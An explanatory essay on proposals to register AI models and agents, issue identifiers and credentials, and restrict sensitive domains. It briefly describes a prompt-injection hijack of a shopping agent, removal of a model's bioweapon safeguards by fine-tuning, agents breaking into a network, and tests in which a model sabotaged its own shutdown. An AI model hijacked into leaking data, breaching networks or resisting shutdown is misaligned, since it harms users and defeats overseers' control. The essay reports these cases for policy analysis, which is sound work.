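# Registering AI systems and restricting what they may do in sensitive domains

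## What registration, identifiers and restricted domains mean

Registering an AI system means entering it, or the party responsible for it, in an official list. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several such lists, usually together with identifiers and restricted domains. An identifier is a number or code unique to one entry. A restricted domain is an area of activity, such as biology or financial trading, in which the law bans AI systems, allows them only with permission, or reserves certain decisions for people.

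Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, and they complain that the press uses "AI legislation" to cover everything from deepfakes to rogue systems. People talk about registers about as loosely. In mid-2026 Senator Mark Warner wanted a federal registry of trusted AI agents, as CBS News reported in *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, and on 12 November Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on "agent codes", as Teige (2026) reported in *Estonia's Code for AI*. What such a scheme can do depends on what goes into the list and what the state may do with an entry.

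### Models, systems, agents and instances

Suppose a shopper tells an AI agent to find a washing machine for under 500 euros and buy it. Such software exists. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which can compare products in a web browser and order them. A law could assign a registration number at any of several levels of this errand.

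A model is a large neural network that takes in a request as a string of numbers, performs a vast number of additions and multiplications on them, and produces an output such as a sentence. A model alone cannot do things like make a purchase. It becomes a system once a company gives it an interface to the world, such as an internet connection. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) uses the word "system" in roughly this way. One system can run on different models, as ChatGPT did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A system is an agent if it can take a fairly general instruction, make a plan and carry it out with tools, without a person approving each step.

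Now the agent starts three copies of itself. One reads reviews, one compares delivery dates, and one fills in the order form. The original and each running copy are all instances, so the shopper has used one model and one system, but four instances. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats an instance as roughly one chat session, with its user and its history, and calls copies of this sort the "descendants" of the instance that made them.

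The difference matters when something goes wrong. Say a review page contains hidden instructions that hijack the first copy, which then sends the shopper's card details to a stranger. All four copies run on the same model from the same company, so an investigator could not tell from the model's number which of them misbehaved. Numbering every instance would make that possible, but entries would constantly be added to and removed from the register, since most instances last minutes. Lawyers do not agree on how many agents the errand involved. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an agent that spawns seventeen copies to do a household chore. Months later, nobody can say whose agent took the unlawful step.

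### Registration, notification, licensing and inventories

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield defines a registration rule as one that lets a person, a company or a type of product take part in a jurisdiction's economy only if a government agency knows about it. The examples in Hadfield (2026), *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, include cars, which carry a vehicle identification number, and companies, which file the name and address of someone who will accept legal papers. Registration need not require passing a test. The registry for large models that Hadfield and two co-authors proposed in 2023 would have asked developers only to disclose how much computing power and data went into the model, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. Registration gives the state a standing list, a party to write to or sue, and an entry that it can later suspend or cancel.

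Notification requires less than registration, because a party only has to tell the authority about an event. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mostly worked this way. A developer training a model above a set size had to inform the government and share the results of its safety tests. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025. Notification gives officials information but no registry entry they can cancel, and it depends on the party's own view of whether the event counts. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and doubt about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

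Licensing requires a firm to get approval before it builds or uses a system, and it is the only instrument that lets the state refuse in advance. It also demands the most of the state, which needs a standard to judge against. Hadfield doubts that one is available, because AI systems are so opaque and change so fast that it is "almost impossible to specify in any detail" what developers should have to do. Statutes do not always use the terms "registration" and "licensing" consistently. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" a pesticide only after reviewing its risks, so its register is in effect a licensing scheme.

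An internal inventory is a list that an organisation keeps of its own AI systems. Officials see it only if a law lets them ask for it. A firm can hardly register its agents if it does not know which ones it runs, and many firms seem not to know. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the password-like codes that programs use to call online services. When several agents share a key, the log shows the same key whichever agent acted.

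### Identifiers and credentials

An identifier by itself does not prove who sent it, because anyone can copy it. If the shopping agent gives a shop the number 4417, the shop learns only that the sender knows that number. In some cases, agents already send their names with requests to online services, but as Chan and colleagues point out, an attacker can send the same name.

A credential closes this gap with a pair of matching numbers. Its holder keeps one secret, the private key, and publishes the other, the public key. The shop sends the agent a random string that it has never used before. The agent uses its private key to compute a signature on that string, and the shop checks the signature against the public key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature. An impostor who has copied the identifier, and even recorded earlier signatures, cannot produce a valid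 signature for a new string.

So far the shop knows only that it is dealing with the holder of a certain key, not whom to sue. For that, someone must verify the identity of a person or company and then link it to the agent or its actions, a step Chan and colleagues call identity binding. They compare it to a licence plate, which can be traced through a registry to a driver. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for a legal claim.

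An agent's key is data, so it can leak or be copied along with the agent. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce that an instance is unique unless its credential is bound to a particular piece of hardware. They also stress that proof of what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model gives different outputs even to the same input. The hijacked copy in the washing-machine example would pass every check, because it holds a genuine key and belongs to a real customer. The credential would still make the copy traceable to the customer and the company.

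### Three kinds of restriction and two places to apply them

A law can restrict a domain in three ways. For example, it can ban the shopping agent from buying firearms, let it trade shares only with a regulator's permission, or let it prepare any purchase above 1,000 euros but require a person to confirm it. The third kind of restriction keeps most of the agent's usefulness, but how well it protects depends on how carefully the person reads what is on the screen.

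Each of these rules has to be enforced somewhere. One option is to enforce it in the model itself, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. This works as long as the developer controls the model. Arbel and colleagues recount an experiment by MIT researchers with a Meta model that cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model refused when asked how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The researchers then spent roughly $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model answered. A restriction inside an open-weight model, which anybody can download, therefore depends partly on users choosing to leave it in place.

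The alternative is a control point outside the model, where a harmful plan needs something from an identifiable party such as a DNA supplier, an exchange or a bank. Chan and colleagues make the same distinction in road safety, between driver training and measures like traffic lights and speed cameras. A check at a DNA supplier works the same way whichever model gave the advice, even if someone has removed that model's safeguards. But it catches only plans that pass through the supplier. An agent can talk a lonely person into something without any supplier, so the model and the service that runs it are nearly the only places to control manipulation.

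Identification and restriction can exist separately. Estonia's planned code is mainly an identification rule, which would let authorities check on whose behalf an agent acts, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Proposals combine the two because each is weak alone. A register lets an authority distinguish the agents it admits to a domain from those it keeps out, and gives it something to take away from an agent that breaks the rules. In Hadfield's account, the authority revokes the registration of an agent that has broken the law. If the law also requires everyone who deals with agents to check the register, revocation "can quickly shut off the economic value of an agent". But an agent that doesn't need to deal with law-abiding people or businesses loses little when they turn it away.

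### From robots to the dispute over what to regulate

The idea of a register is older than the current generation of AI. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its summary of *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017). The resolution itself, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), calls for an EU-wide system of registration for advanced robots, "where relevant and necessary for specific categories", possibly under a new European agency. The annex gives traceability as the purpose. To help victims find compensation, the resolution also asks the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider giving each robot an individual registration number. Anyone dealing with the robot could use the number to look up the compensation fund behind it, the limits of the fund's liability for property damage and the names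 of those who had paid in. The same list of options for the Commission to study includes the resolution's best-known suggestion, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots.

The document also contains early forms of the restrictions. Its model licence for users forbids them to turn a robot into a weapon. The licence for designers requires them to get a favourable opinion from an ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment, and the resolution itself calls for human control over intelligent machines at all times. None of this was binding, and the Commission could decline to follow the resolution as long as it gave reasons (Insurance Journal, 2017).

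The resolution's definition of a smart robot includes "at least a minor physical support", meaning some kind of body, so the register would have excluded agents made purely of software. Yet elsewhere the resolution raises concerns about machines that choose their counterparties, negotiate terms and conclude contracts, as a shopping agent does.

Large language models revived the question. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and at a Senate hearing in May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked US senators to create an agency to license the most capable models. A representative of IBM disagreed at the same hearing, arguing that Congress should regulate only applications of AI, such as its use in credit decisions or in screening job applicants. Hadfield's registry proposal followed in July.

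Arbel and colleagues call IBM's position myopic and argue for regulating AI as a technology, with approval required before development and deployment. They contend that some risks come with the technology wherever it is used, because highly capable autonomous systems are unpredictable and hard to understand. A separate statute for every risk would be slow to write and full of gaps. People also use general-purpose systems in ways their developers never intended, and regulators cannot track every use. An approval process can catch harms that legislators did not foresee. They consider lawsuits after the event inadequate because courts are short of resources and victims will often be unable to trace the harm to a particular wrongdoer. They accept that narrower laws, such as those against AI fraud, belong beside the general regime.

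The case for regulating only the uses of AI starts from how the law treats other tools. Perault (2025), who works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with money in AI companies, writes in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that no single law governs how computers are built, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) states the general principle that regulation should be technology neutral. The DEFIANCE Act, a US bill against fake intimate images, is an example. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* notes with approval that the bill applies whether the culprit used an image generator or drew the picture pixel by pixel in Microsoft Paint. Regulators also have experience with this approach. Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2025) note in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative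 AI in Regulation* that regulators were applying sector rules to predictive systems in employment, credit and housing for years before ChatGPT. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that rules aimed at a technology whose uses are still unknown can be too broad and too narrow at once. This is a problem for the argument from unforeseen harms, since whoever grants the approval has to guess at the same unknown uses.

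Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can find the user afterwards. With a fake intimate image, there is usually a person who made or spread it, and a law on uses can punish that person. But an agent that has worked alone for days, through copies that no longer exist, may leave no such person to find. Hadfield also compares AI to electricity, another general-purpose technology, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that run on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would instead aim the rules for the most advanced AI at the large companies that develop it.

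Restrictions on sensitive domains can be compatible with even a strict use-only view. A duty to screen DNA orders, for example, binds the seller whatever tool the buyer used. A register of agents is harder to reconcile with that view, because an agent would have to be listed before anyone had done anything wrong.

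## Hadfield's proposal: a register that every business partner must check

Hadfield, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, wants governments to register AI systems before anyone has done wrong with them, because she thinks nobody can regulate what they cannot see. She compares this with how states mapped land and made people take surnames so that tax officials could tell who owed what. The political scientist James Scott calls the result "legibility". Hadfield thinks AI is now illegible because regulators do not know what the most powerful models can do, and courts will not know who is behind an agent.

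Hadfield has proposed a register for each problem. Both rely for enforcement on the businesses that buy a developer's services or deal with an agent. These businesses would have to check the register first, and the state could penalise them if they did not.

### The model register

The model register came first, in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) complained that policymakers knew only what the companies had chosen to tell them. They proposed that developers register any model above a threshold "near and slightly above" GPT-4's capabilities. The developer would send what it knew about the model's training and capabilities to a secure government office, which in the US might belong to the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The developer would keep the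 model and the data files.

The disclosures would be confidential, a deliberate departure from the draft EU AI Act, which would have put details of such models in a public database. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps test results from anyone who might use them to find the model best at something dangerous. But outside researchers, who might spot false statements, would never see the disclosures.

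Models did not have to pass a test to be registered, but in the 2023 version a developer could lose its registration for an inadequate or deceptive disclosure. By 2026 Hadfield had added danger as a ground for suspension. If one developer disclosed a hazardous capability that its competitors had not yet tested for, officials could suspend registrations while they found out more. This makes the scheme considerably stronger than a filing requirement, although developers submit the same paperwork.

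McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out the details, with Hadfield as a co-author. As an example, they suggested that a model should qualify if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- its training data came to at least 10^14 tokens, which are words or pieces of words;
- it uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time while running;
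- its training took at least 10^23 operations and it specialises in, or demonstrably makes it easier to enter, a hazardous field such as biological weapons, nuclear technology or cyberattacks.

They chose the numbers to leave out every model released before January 2024. Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it, and would confirm or update each entry twice a year. One entry could cover a family of similar models, as long as it described the most capable members. The public could look up only whether a model was in the register.

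### The agent register

Hadfield extended the idea to agents in October 2024. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, Hadfield (2024) asks whom you would sue if an agent sold you faulty goods or stole your deposit. You might not be able to find the person who started the agent, who may have given it a single instruction months ago. If you did find and sue that person, you might still lose, because the law mostly holds people responsible for things they should have foreseen, and an agent may do something nobody would have predicted.

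The first of these problems was still small in mid-2025. OpenAI's Operator could not buy groceries until the user had typed in a name and card details, so the shop at least knew the user's name. The companies building agents want to remove the user from this process. If they do, the shop will no longer be able to trace the purchase to a person this way.

Hadfield proposes to solve the first problem by copying company law. A claimant can start a lawsuit against a company by delivering papers to the address it has filed, without having to track down its shareholders. An entry in the agent register would serve the same purpose as that address.

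With a register in place, a legislature would still have to decide who is liable for what an agent does. It could hold the user or the developer liable for everything, or it could let the agent hold assets and be liable for its own debts, as a corporation is. The register would make any of these rules workable, because a claimant needs to know whom to claim against and where to reach them.

### From registration to revocation

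The enforcement mechanism already exists in other areas. US employers face penalties if they knowingly hire someone not authorised to work, and banks must verify who their customers are. McKernon and colleagues add the example of pharmacies, which must confirm that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription before they dispense a controlled drug. In each case the state makes thousands of private parties do the checking, and someone who lacks the right papers finds it hard to do business.

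Suppose a company called Kettleby supplies an agent that runs online shops. Kettleby registers the agent, gives its own legal name and an address for court papers, and receives registration number 2291. The agent then orders 2,000 kettles from a wholesaler for one of the shops. Before accepting the order, the wholesaler's software looks up 2291, finds a valid entry and records the check. The shop's bank and the marketplace that hosts the shop do the same. The state can fine any of them for dealing with an unregistered agent.

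Sales are slow, and after a month the agent starts falsely advertising the kettles as safety-certified. A customer burns her hand, looks up 2291 and serves Kettleby with a lawsuit. A consumer protection authority also investigates and cancels the entry. The next time the wholesaler's software looks up the number, the registration is no longer valid, so the wholesaler refuses the order. The marketplace takes down the shop and the bank stops handling its payments. The agent may still be running on a server somewhere, but no law-abiding business will sell it stock or move its money. The authority did not have to find the server or understand why the agent made the false claim.

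The requirement also gives regulators leverage over foreign developers. Even a company abroad that might ignore a fine could not easily accept losing every commercial customer in a large market.

How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how often businesses check the register. If the bank looks up the number only when it opens the account, it could go on serving the agent for a year after revocation. For models, Hadfield suggests that buyers may need to check as often as every time their software sends the model a request. That is technically demanding, and it would make the register critical infrastructure, since an outage could stop lawful business too.

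If the authority cancels only registration number 2291, Kettleby can register the same program the next morning as 2292. Officials therefore need the power to refuse new registrations from the party behind the agent, at least until it has fixed the problem. They also need a procedure for correcting mistakes, because a wrongful revocation could ruin a small firm before a court hears its appeal.

Suspending a leading model's registration would cut off every business that had built a product on it, most of which would have done nothing wrong. Officials would probably hesitate to do that outside an emergency, and developers would know it. The threat to revoke a single shopkeeping agent's registration is much more credible because it would affect far fewer people.

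It is also unclear who should have to check the register. The 2023 article proposed making it unlawful for anyone, including individuals, to use an unregistered model. The later versions concentrate on businesses, and McKernon and colleagues say that prosecuting members of the public would be a poor use of resources. For agents the duty is broader, since it falls on anyone who transacts with one. But the wholesaler first has to know that its customer is an agent. If an agent fills in the order form under a human name, the wholesaler won't know to check. To catch such agents, it would have to ask all its customers to prove that they are human.

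### The August 2026 workshop design

That burden on ordinary people was one of the concerns at a workshop that Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, hosted on 8 and 9 August 2026. Twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, industry, standards bodies and regulators took part. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the identification scheme that the participants designed. The scheme keeps the idea of a register but makes much less of it compulsory.

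The scheme uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, or PPIDs. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which records its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The agent then receives an identifier that assures a business that someone is answerable for it, without revealing who. In identity systems, "pairwise" normally means that each business sees a different identifier for the same customer. Kettleby's wholesaler might see 7F3 and its bank 91C, so the two could not combine their records to track the agent's activity. Only the registry could trace both identifiers to Kettleby.

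An identifier of this kind tells a business very little about whether to trust the agent, so the registry would also hold an "agent profile". The standard parts of the profile would be:

- a "bill of materials", which lists the models the agent uses, the tests they have been through and the agent's provider;
- the identity of the principal;
- the agent's authorisation, meaning what it may do and who approved this;
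- further fields that depend on the industry, such as a short description of what the agent is trying to achieve.

The agent could let a business query some of these fields and not others. A wholesaler might ask only whether the agent has authority to spend 20,000 euros, while a bank might insist on knowing the principal. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data in escrow and release some or all of it only through due process of law after the agent had caused harm. The customer with the burned hand would then have to go through a legal procedure to learn Kettleby's name, whereas under the proposal in the PNAS paper (Hadfield's 2026 article setting out both registers) she could look it up.

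The requirements would be stricter for higher-stakes activities. People can pay cash without showing identification, but they need it to open a bank account. Similarly, an agent might have to supply more information before it opens an account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological material. Hadfield and her co-authors also discuss limiting agents' access to payment systems, though they worry that strict limits would push agents towards cryptocurrencies.

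The largest difference from the PNAS paper is that verification is optional. A business may ignore identity, confirm only that a PPID exists, or query the profile. The design also needs no new law or government body at first, because companies could build it from existing and proposed technical standards. That makes it much easier to start, but revocation loses most of its force as an off-switch, because it harms an agent only if other businesses check for it. A wholesaler selling kettles has little reason to turn away a customer who pays in advance. Banks already have to identify their customers by law, but a company that rents out chips may have no such duty, in which case even the stricter check is voluntary.

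Another limitation of private registries, which Hadfield points out in a footnote to the PNAS paper, is that they can manage relations only between the parties to a deal and among their own members. If Kettleby's agent copies a photographer's pictures for its advertisements, the photographer has no contract with anyone in the scheme. Hadfield concludes that reaching such outsiders would require public registration. McKernon and colleagues also wanted the government to run the model registry with little outsourcing, and cited the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. The workshop design makes most sense as a first stage in which companies build the system, before a legislature makes its use compulsory where voluntary checks have failed.

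In some places the law already specifies who is responsible. A reader commenting on the Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu article notes that under the EU AI Act, a firm takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The reader concedes that this rule covers only high-risk systems and does not help one agent identify another.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a rival, voluntary register that uses legal protection, in particular limited liability, to attract participants. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, and standard registration adds the legal protections. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is money set aside for claims, and agreed terms for resolving disputes. Werbach expects insurers to use the register's information, so that the system sustains itself without government mandates. But if the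 bond is small, limited liability leaves victims to bear the rest of the loss. As a backstop, Werbach would let courts "pierce the veil", which in company law means holding the owners liable after all.

### Could a government run it?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford University, examines whether schemes like the 2023 registry would work. It covers disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, is also a co-author of this paper. The team does not reject registration but thinks it is much harder than it looks.

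Their first concern is the threshold. Regulators would like to register dangerous models, but researchers have no agreed way to measure properties such as catastrophic risk. Size and computing power are easier to measure but are poor substitutes, because better methods keep producing small models that match older large ones. A model can also cross the threshold after officials have reviewed it, when somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools. And companies design products to stay below thresholds, as Nvidia did when the US restricted exports of powerful chips to China and it made a slower chip that fell just under the limit.

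Guha and colleagues also doubt that agencies could handle the work. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 120,000 models when they wrote, and officials could be overwhelmed if even a small share of them qualified. Someone would also have to verify what developers wrote, which may take a full audit. Clinical trials are a discouraging precedent, since one study found that almost 55% of the trials it sampled violated federal reporting rules. Officials had avoided imposing penalties for late reporting, which can reach thousands of dollars a day.

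The clinical trial rules depend on an agency that is willing to fine people. Hadfield's scheme depends less on such an agency, because a developer whose customers refuse to buy loses money without any official acting. McKernon and colleagues favour buyer checks for this reason. But a buyer can confirm only that an entry exists. If the developer has lied about its safety tests, the buyer will still see a valid registration. Someone also has to penalise buyers who do not check, so the scheme still needs a determined enforcement agency to some extent.

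The agent register does better on this test than the model register because officials can verify a name and an address far more easily than a claim about what a model can do, and they need no threshold for computing power. Its difficulty is the number of agents it would have to cover. In 2024 Hadfield quoted Mark Zuckerberg's expectation of "more AI agents than there are people", and many of those agents would exist only briefly. Software can handle the look-ups, but people still have to carry out investigations and revocations.

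Guha and colleagues are more sceptical of licensing. Safety standards work best when they imitate real use, as a crash test does for cars, but a general-purpose model has no particular use to imitate. Developers update their models constantly, and the licensing authority would have to decide which updates require a new application. Large companies can absorb the cost of compliance better than small ones, so licensing could protect incumbents from competition.

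Hadfield's register avoids these objections as long as agents do not have to meet a standard to be registered. But she also expects legislatures to adopt rules on how developers must train agents, and would revoke the registration of agents that do not comply. Enforcing those rules would in effect turn the register into a licensing scheme, like the US pesticide register. Guha and colleagues warn about this kind of drift between regulatory categories. Revocation is therefore more feasible for fraud, which existing law already covers, than for unsafe training, for which nobody has yet written a standard.

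Guha and colleagues would first collect reports of adverse events, as the US already does for medical devices and aviation. They accept that a register would help with this, because officials need to know whether two reports concern the same system. Besides identifiers, the 2026 workshop proposed a similar kind of reporting, called "model deployment cards". In these regular reports, companies would publish how their models behave after release, including misuse by customers and attempts by agents to escape. Publication would be voluntary at first, perhaps every quarter.

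### Open-weight models and the threshold

The PNAS paper leaves open whether a business should have to check the register when it downloads an open-weight model and runs it internally. Hadfield adds that open-weight models do not currently count as frontier models, because they are considerably smaller than GPT-4.

Hadfield's remark is out of date, because the best open-weight models are now only months behind the leading closed ones and far ahead of the GPT-4 of 2023. It was already doubtful in one respect when Hadfield made it, since McKernon and colleagues had noted in 2024 that the model trained on the most data at the time was Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta.

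A threshold just above GPT-4's capabilities would therefore include open-weight models, along with many others that nobody would now call frontier models. Hadfield always expected the threshold to move, but the register's two purposes require different thresholds. If the aim is to show officials what is new, the threshold should rise with the frontier, because an open-weight model that trails by some months will seldom surprise officials who have already read the disclosures for the closed models ahead of it. If the aim is to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, the threshold has to stay low enough to include capable open-weight models, and the number of entries then grows as Guha and colleagues fear.

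Even with the right threshold, revocation is weaker for models that businesses can download. The developer of a closed model can stop the service because every request goes through its servers, but a business that has downloaded a model has its own copy. After a revocation, the business would have to notice and stop using that copy, which a careful company would probably do. Someone who wants the model for a crime would keep using it, and no supplier could cut off their access.

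### Stolen and misleading identifiers

Another reader of the workshop article objects that PPIDs are merely software and depend on agents presenting their credentials voluntarily. A hijacked agent or an unaudited copy, the reader argues, may complete a deal before any registry records it. The reader proposes building identity into the chips that agents run on and having the hardware block forbidden payments.

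The complaint about software has some merit, because the credentials that agents carry today are poor. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes them as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets", which means roughly that anyone with a copy can use them in many places. Theft is a particular problem for Hadfield's scheme, since an innocent company could lose its registration if a thief traded under the number 2291. *Agent Authenticator* proposes a remedy similar to the passkeys people use to log in to websites. The agent's key stays in hardware and works for only one service, and a person signs a statement of what the agent may do. Otsuka and colleagues describe a simpler improvement, a token that is useless without a fresh signature from the agent's private key.

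Even with a secure key, an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out. Hardware attestation addresses this by having a chip measure the software running on it and sign the measurement with a key that nobody can extract. A business can then compare the measurement with that of the version the company registered. *VET Your Agent* (2025) notes that current schemes also trust the host, the party whose computers run the agent, although a dishonest host could forge the agent's output.

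No chip can ensure that what an operator declares in an agent profile is true. Otsuka and colleagues note that today's equivalents, agent cards, contain whatever the operator chooses to declare, and that no third party vouches for the model's origin or behaviour. If the registry in the workshop design only stored what Kettleby entered, a business would learn only what Kettleby wanted it to believe. The registry would have to verify at least the principal and the authorisation, which would cost money and take time.

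The register would still be needed with better hardware, because even a perfect key would not give the customer with the burned hand an address. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) add in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols cannot show whether the person who authorized an agent to act had the right to do so.

Neither remedy affects an agent that has no principal, or one whose owner runs it on a private computer and never registers it. The scheme affects such an agent only when it tries to deal with a business that checks the register. A bank or a chip-rental company could reasonably demand a hardware key and attestation then, while a kettle wholesaler could require less.

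## What counts as one agent: instance IDs and the algorithmic corporation

Kettleby's agent was easy to register because it was one program with one owner. Other agents will not be so easy to separate and count, so a legislature creating a register has to decide what gets a number before any business can look one up.

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel and colleagues, opens with the story of the seventeen copies, which is set in 2030 and shows how much depends on this choice. A householder lets Claude, Anthropic's assistant, speed up a slow internet connection, and Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, while others consult an analysis service built on GPT-7, an imagined OpenAI model. A cluster of agents running Qwen, a cheap open-weight model from China, probes the router and nearby access points. Amazon's Alexa, which manages the devices in the house, coordinates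 with all of them. The Qwen agents also consult MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service that runs its own AIs.

The connection gets faster. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. One or more of the AIs got in with default passwords. The best lead is a log entry showing that a route was approved under the name "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", but nobody claims that agent, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

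The number of register entries depends on the unit:

| What gets a number | Entries in this story | What the FBI could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | Three named models, plus whatever Alexa and MeshBoost run on | Which companies trained the models |
| Each deployment (one company's service built on a model) | Four, or five if a company hosts the Qwen agents | Which companies ran the services |
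| Each instance | Eighteen Claudes, plus an unknown number of others | Which copy acted, if the records survive |
| Each responsible owner | Three or four: the householder, the firms behind the analysis service and MeshBoost, and perhaps a stranger | Whom to question |

A register of owners would give the FBI someone to question, but it would put the eighteen Claudes and Alexa under the householder's single entry. An authority that cancelled that entry over one copy's mistake would shut down every agent in the house. As in the washing-machine example, only an ID number for each instance could distinguish the copy that broke in from the rest.

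### IDs for single instances

Chan and colleagues proposed such numbers in 2024. They compare them to aircraft tail numbers, which an inspector can use to look up the maintenance history of a particular plane and information about its type. An instance's ID would consist of a set of attributes and a two-part identifier, with one part for the system and one for the instance. As attributes, they tentatively suggest the system card (the developer's document on how the system works and how it performed in tests), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. An ID could also include details such as the instance's instructions or its user's name, and the issuer could show sensitive items only to certain parties.

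The company that runs the system would issue the IDs, since it can see when a user opens a new chat, but it would need rules for less obvious cases. Chan and colleagues would let a saved chat keep its ID when the user reloads it. If the user asks for a different answer and continues from there, the conversation splits into two branches, and each would get its own ID linked to the original. In the household story, Anthropic would have issued eighteen linked IDs, signed them and tied each one to its instance's output, so that another service could detect an altered, forged or borrowed ID. The mysterious build 3847.20b came with only a name. With a signature, the FBI could at least have checked whether Anthropic's servers had run it.

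Police and online services would want these IDs more than users would. In one of the paper's scenarios, a fraudster's agent starts several sub-agents on different companies' systems to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably do this by tracing internet addresses, so IDs might only save time. The case for IDs is stronger when an agent malfunctions and spams many websites at once. Each site can cancel the access code it gave the agent, but that does not protect other sites. If the sites all report the same ID to the company running the agent, the company can find that instance and shut it down.

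Users have little reason to show an ID, so services would have to give them an incentive. Services could slow down agents that present no ID, or exempt agents that do from CAPTCHAs. Governments could require IDs for large payments. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and they would not exclude instances without an ID.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. The largest is that someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no company to issue an ID, which may well be true of the Qwen agents. They suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites security certificates, but leave the details to others. Even a company that issues IDs cannot see every agent. A user can build one that sends some requests to one company's instance and some to another's, and neither company will know that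 the combination exists. A user can also shed a bad record by pasting the old conversation into a new chat. People can lend IDs, much as adults buy alcohol for minors, and a forged ID could bring suspicion on an innocent user. The attributes attached to an ID may also be out of date. For example, OpenAI had not revised GPT-4's system card by April 2024, although it had released new versions of the model. An ID that follows a personal assistant for years would reveal a great deal about its user to advertisers and governments, and would give them a fixed target to influence.

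One problem is that new instances, and therefore new identities, cost almost nothing. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) would make identities scarce by tying them to hardware. At its two highest levels of assurance, each identity needs its own physical device, such as the security chip in a computer, so someone who wanted a thousand such identities would have to buy a thousand devices. Agents without a device could still join at a lower, clearly marked level. The design is an individual's draft, which the body that publishes internet standards has not endorsed. It differs sharply from the other proposals because an agent can enrol without a human operator and no official can revoke its identity. A shop could confirm that it is dealing with the same agent as last year, but the registry would not give a victim anyone to sue.

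### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from thick identity, which separates AI agents from one another as actors, each with its own reasonably stable goals. Linked instance IDs could do much to establish thin identity, but they do not establish thick identity, because a list of eighteen Claude instances doesn't show whether they act as one agent or eighteen.

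Identifying an AI agent can matter to a court even when it can already identify the human behind it. Sometimes that human is abroad, dead or penniless, but Arbel and colleagues rest their case mainly on the limits of supervision. They compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. The law may hold Walmart liable if it hired carelessly, but it also punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. The user of an AI agent often can't predict its decisions, and checking each one would cost more than the agent is worth. Penalizing the user then prevents little misconduct, and the law would do better to penalize the agent itself.

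That requires targeting the right agent. If a court always blames Anna for the crimes of her identical twin, Betty, and Betty cares nothing for her sister, Betty can do as she likes. If each twin is instead content as long as either of them prospers, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and sign her own property over to Betty before the court can seize it. The court should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, and it can only tell which case it faces by knowing what they want.

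Nobody can look this up for AIs. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which Palisade Research, a non-profit, tried to shut down AI models. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted became more resistant when told they had no other copies. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. The evidence is thin, since small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour for many reasons, but it suggests that no general rule, such as "one model, one agent", will fit every system.

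### The algorithmic corporation

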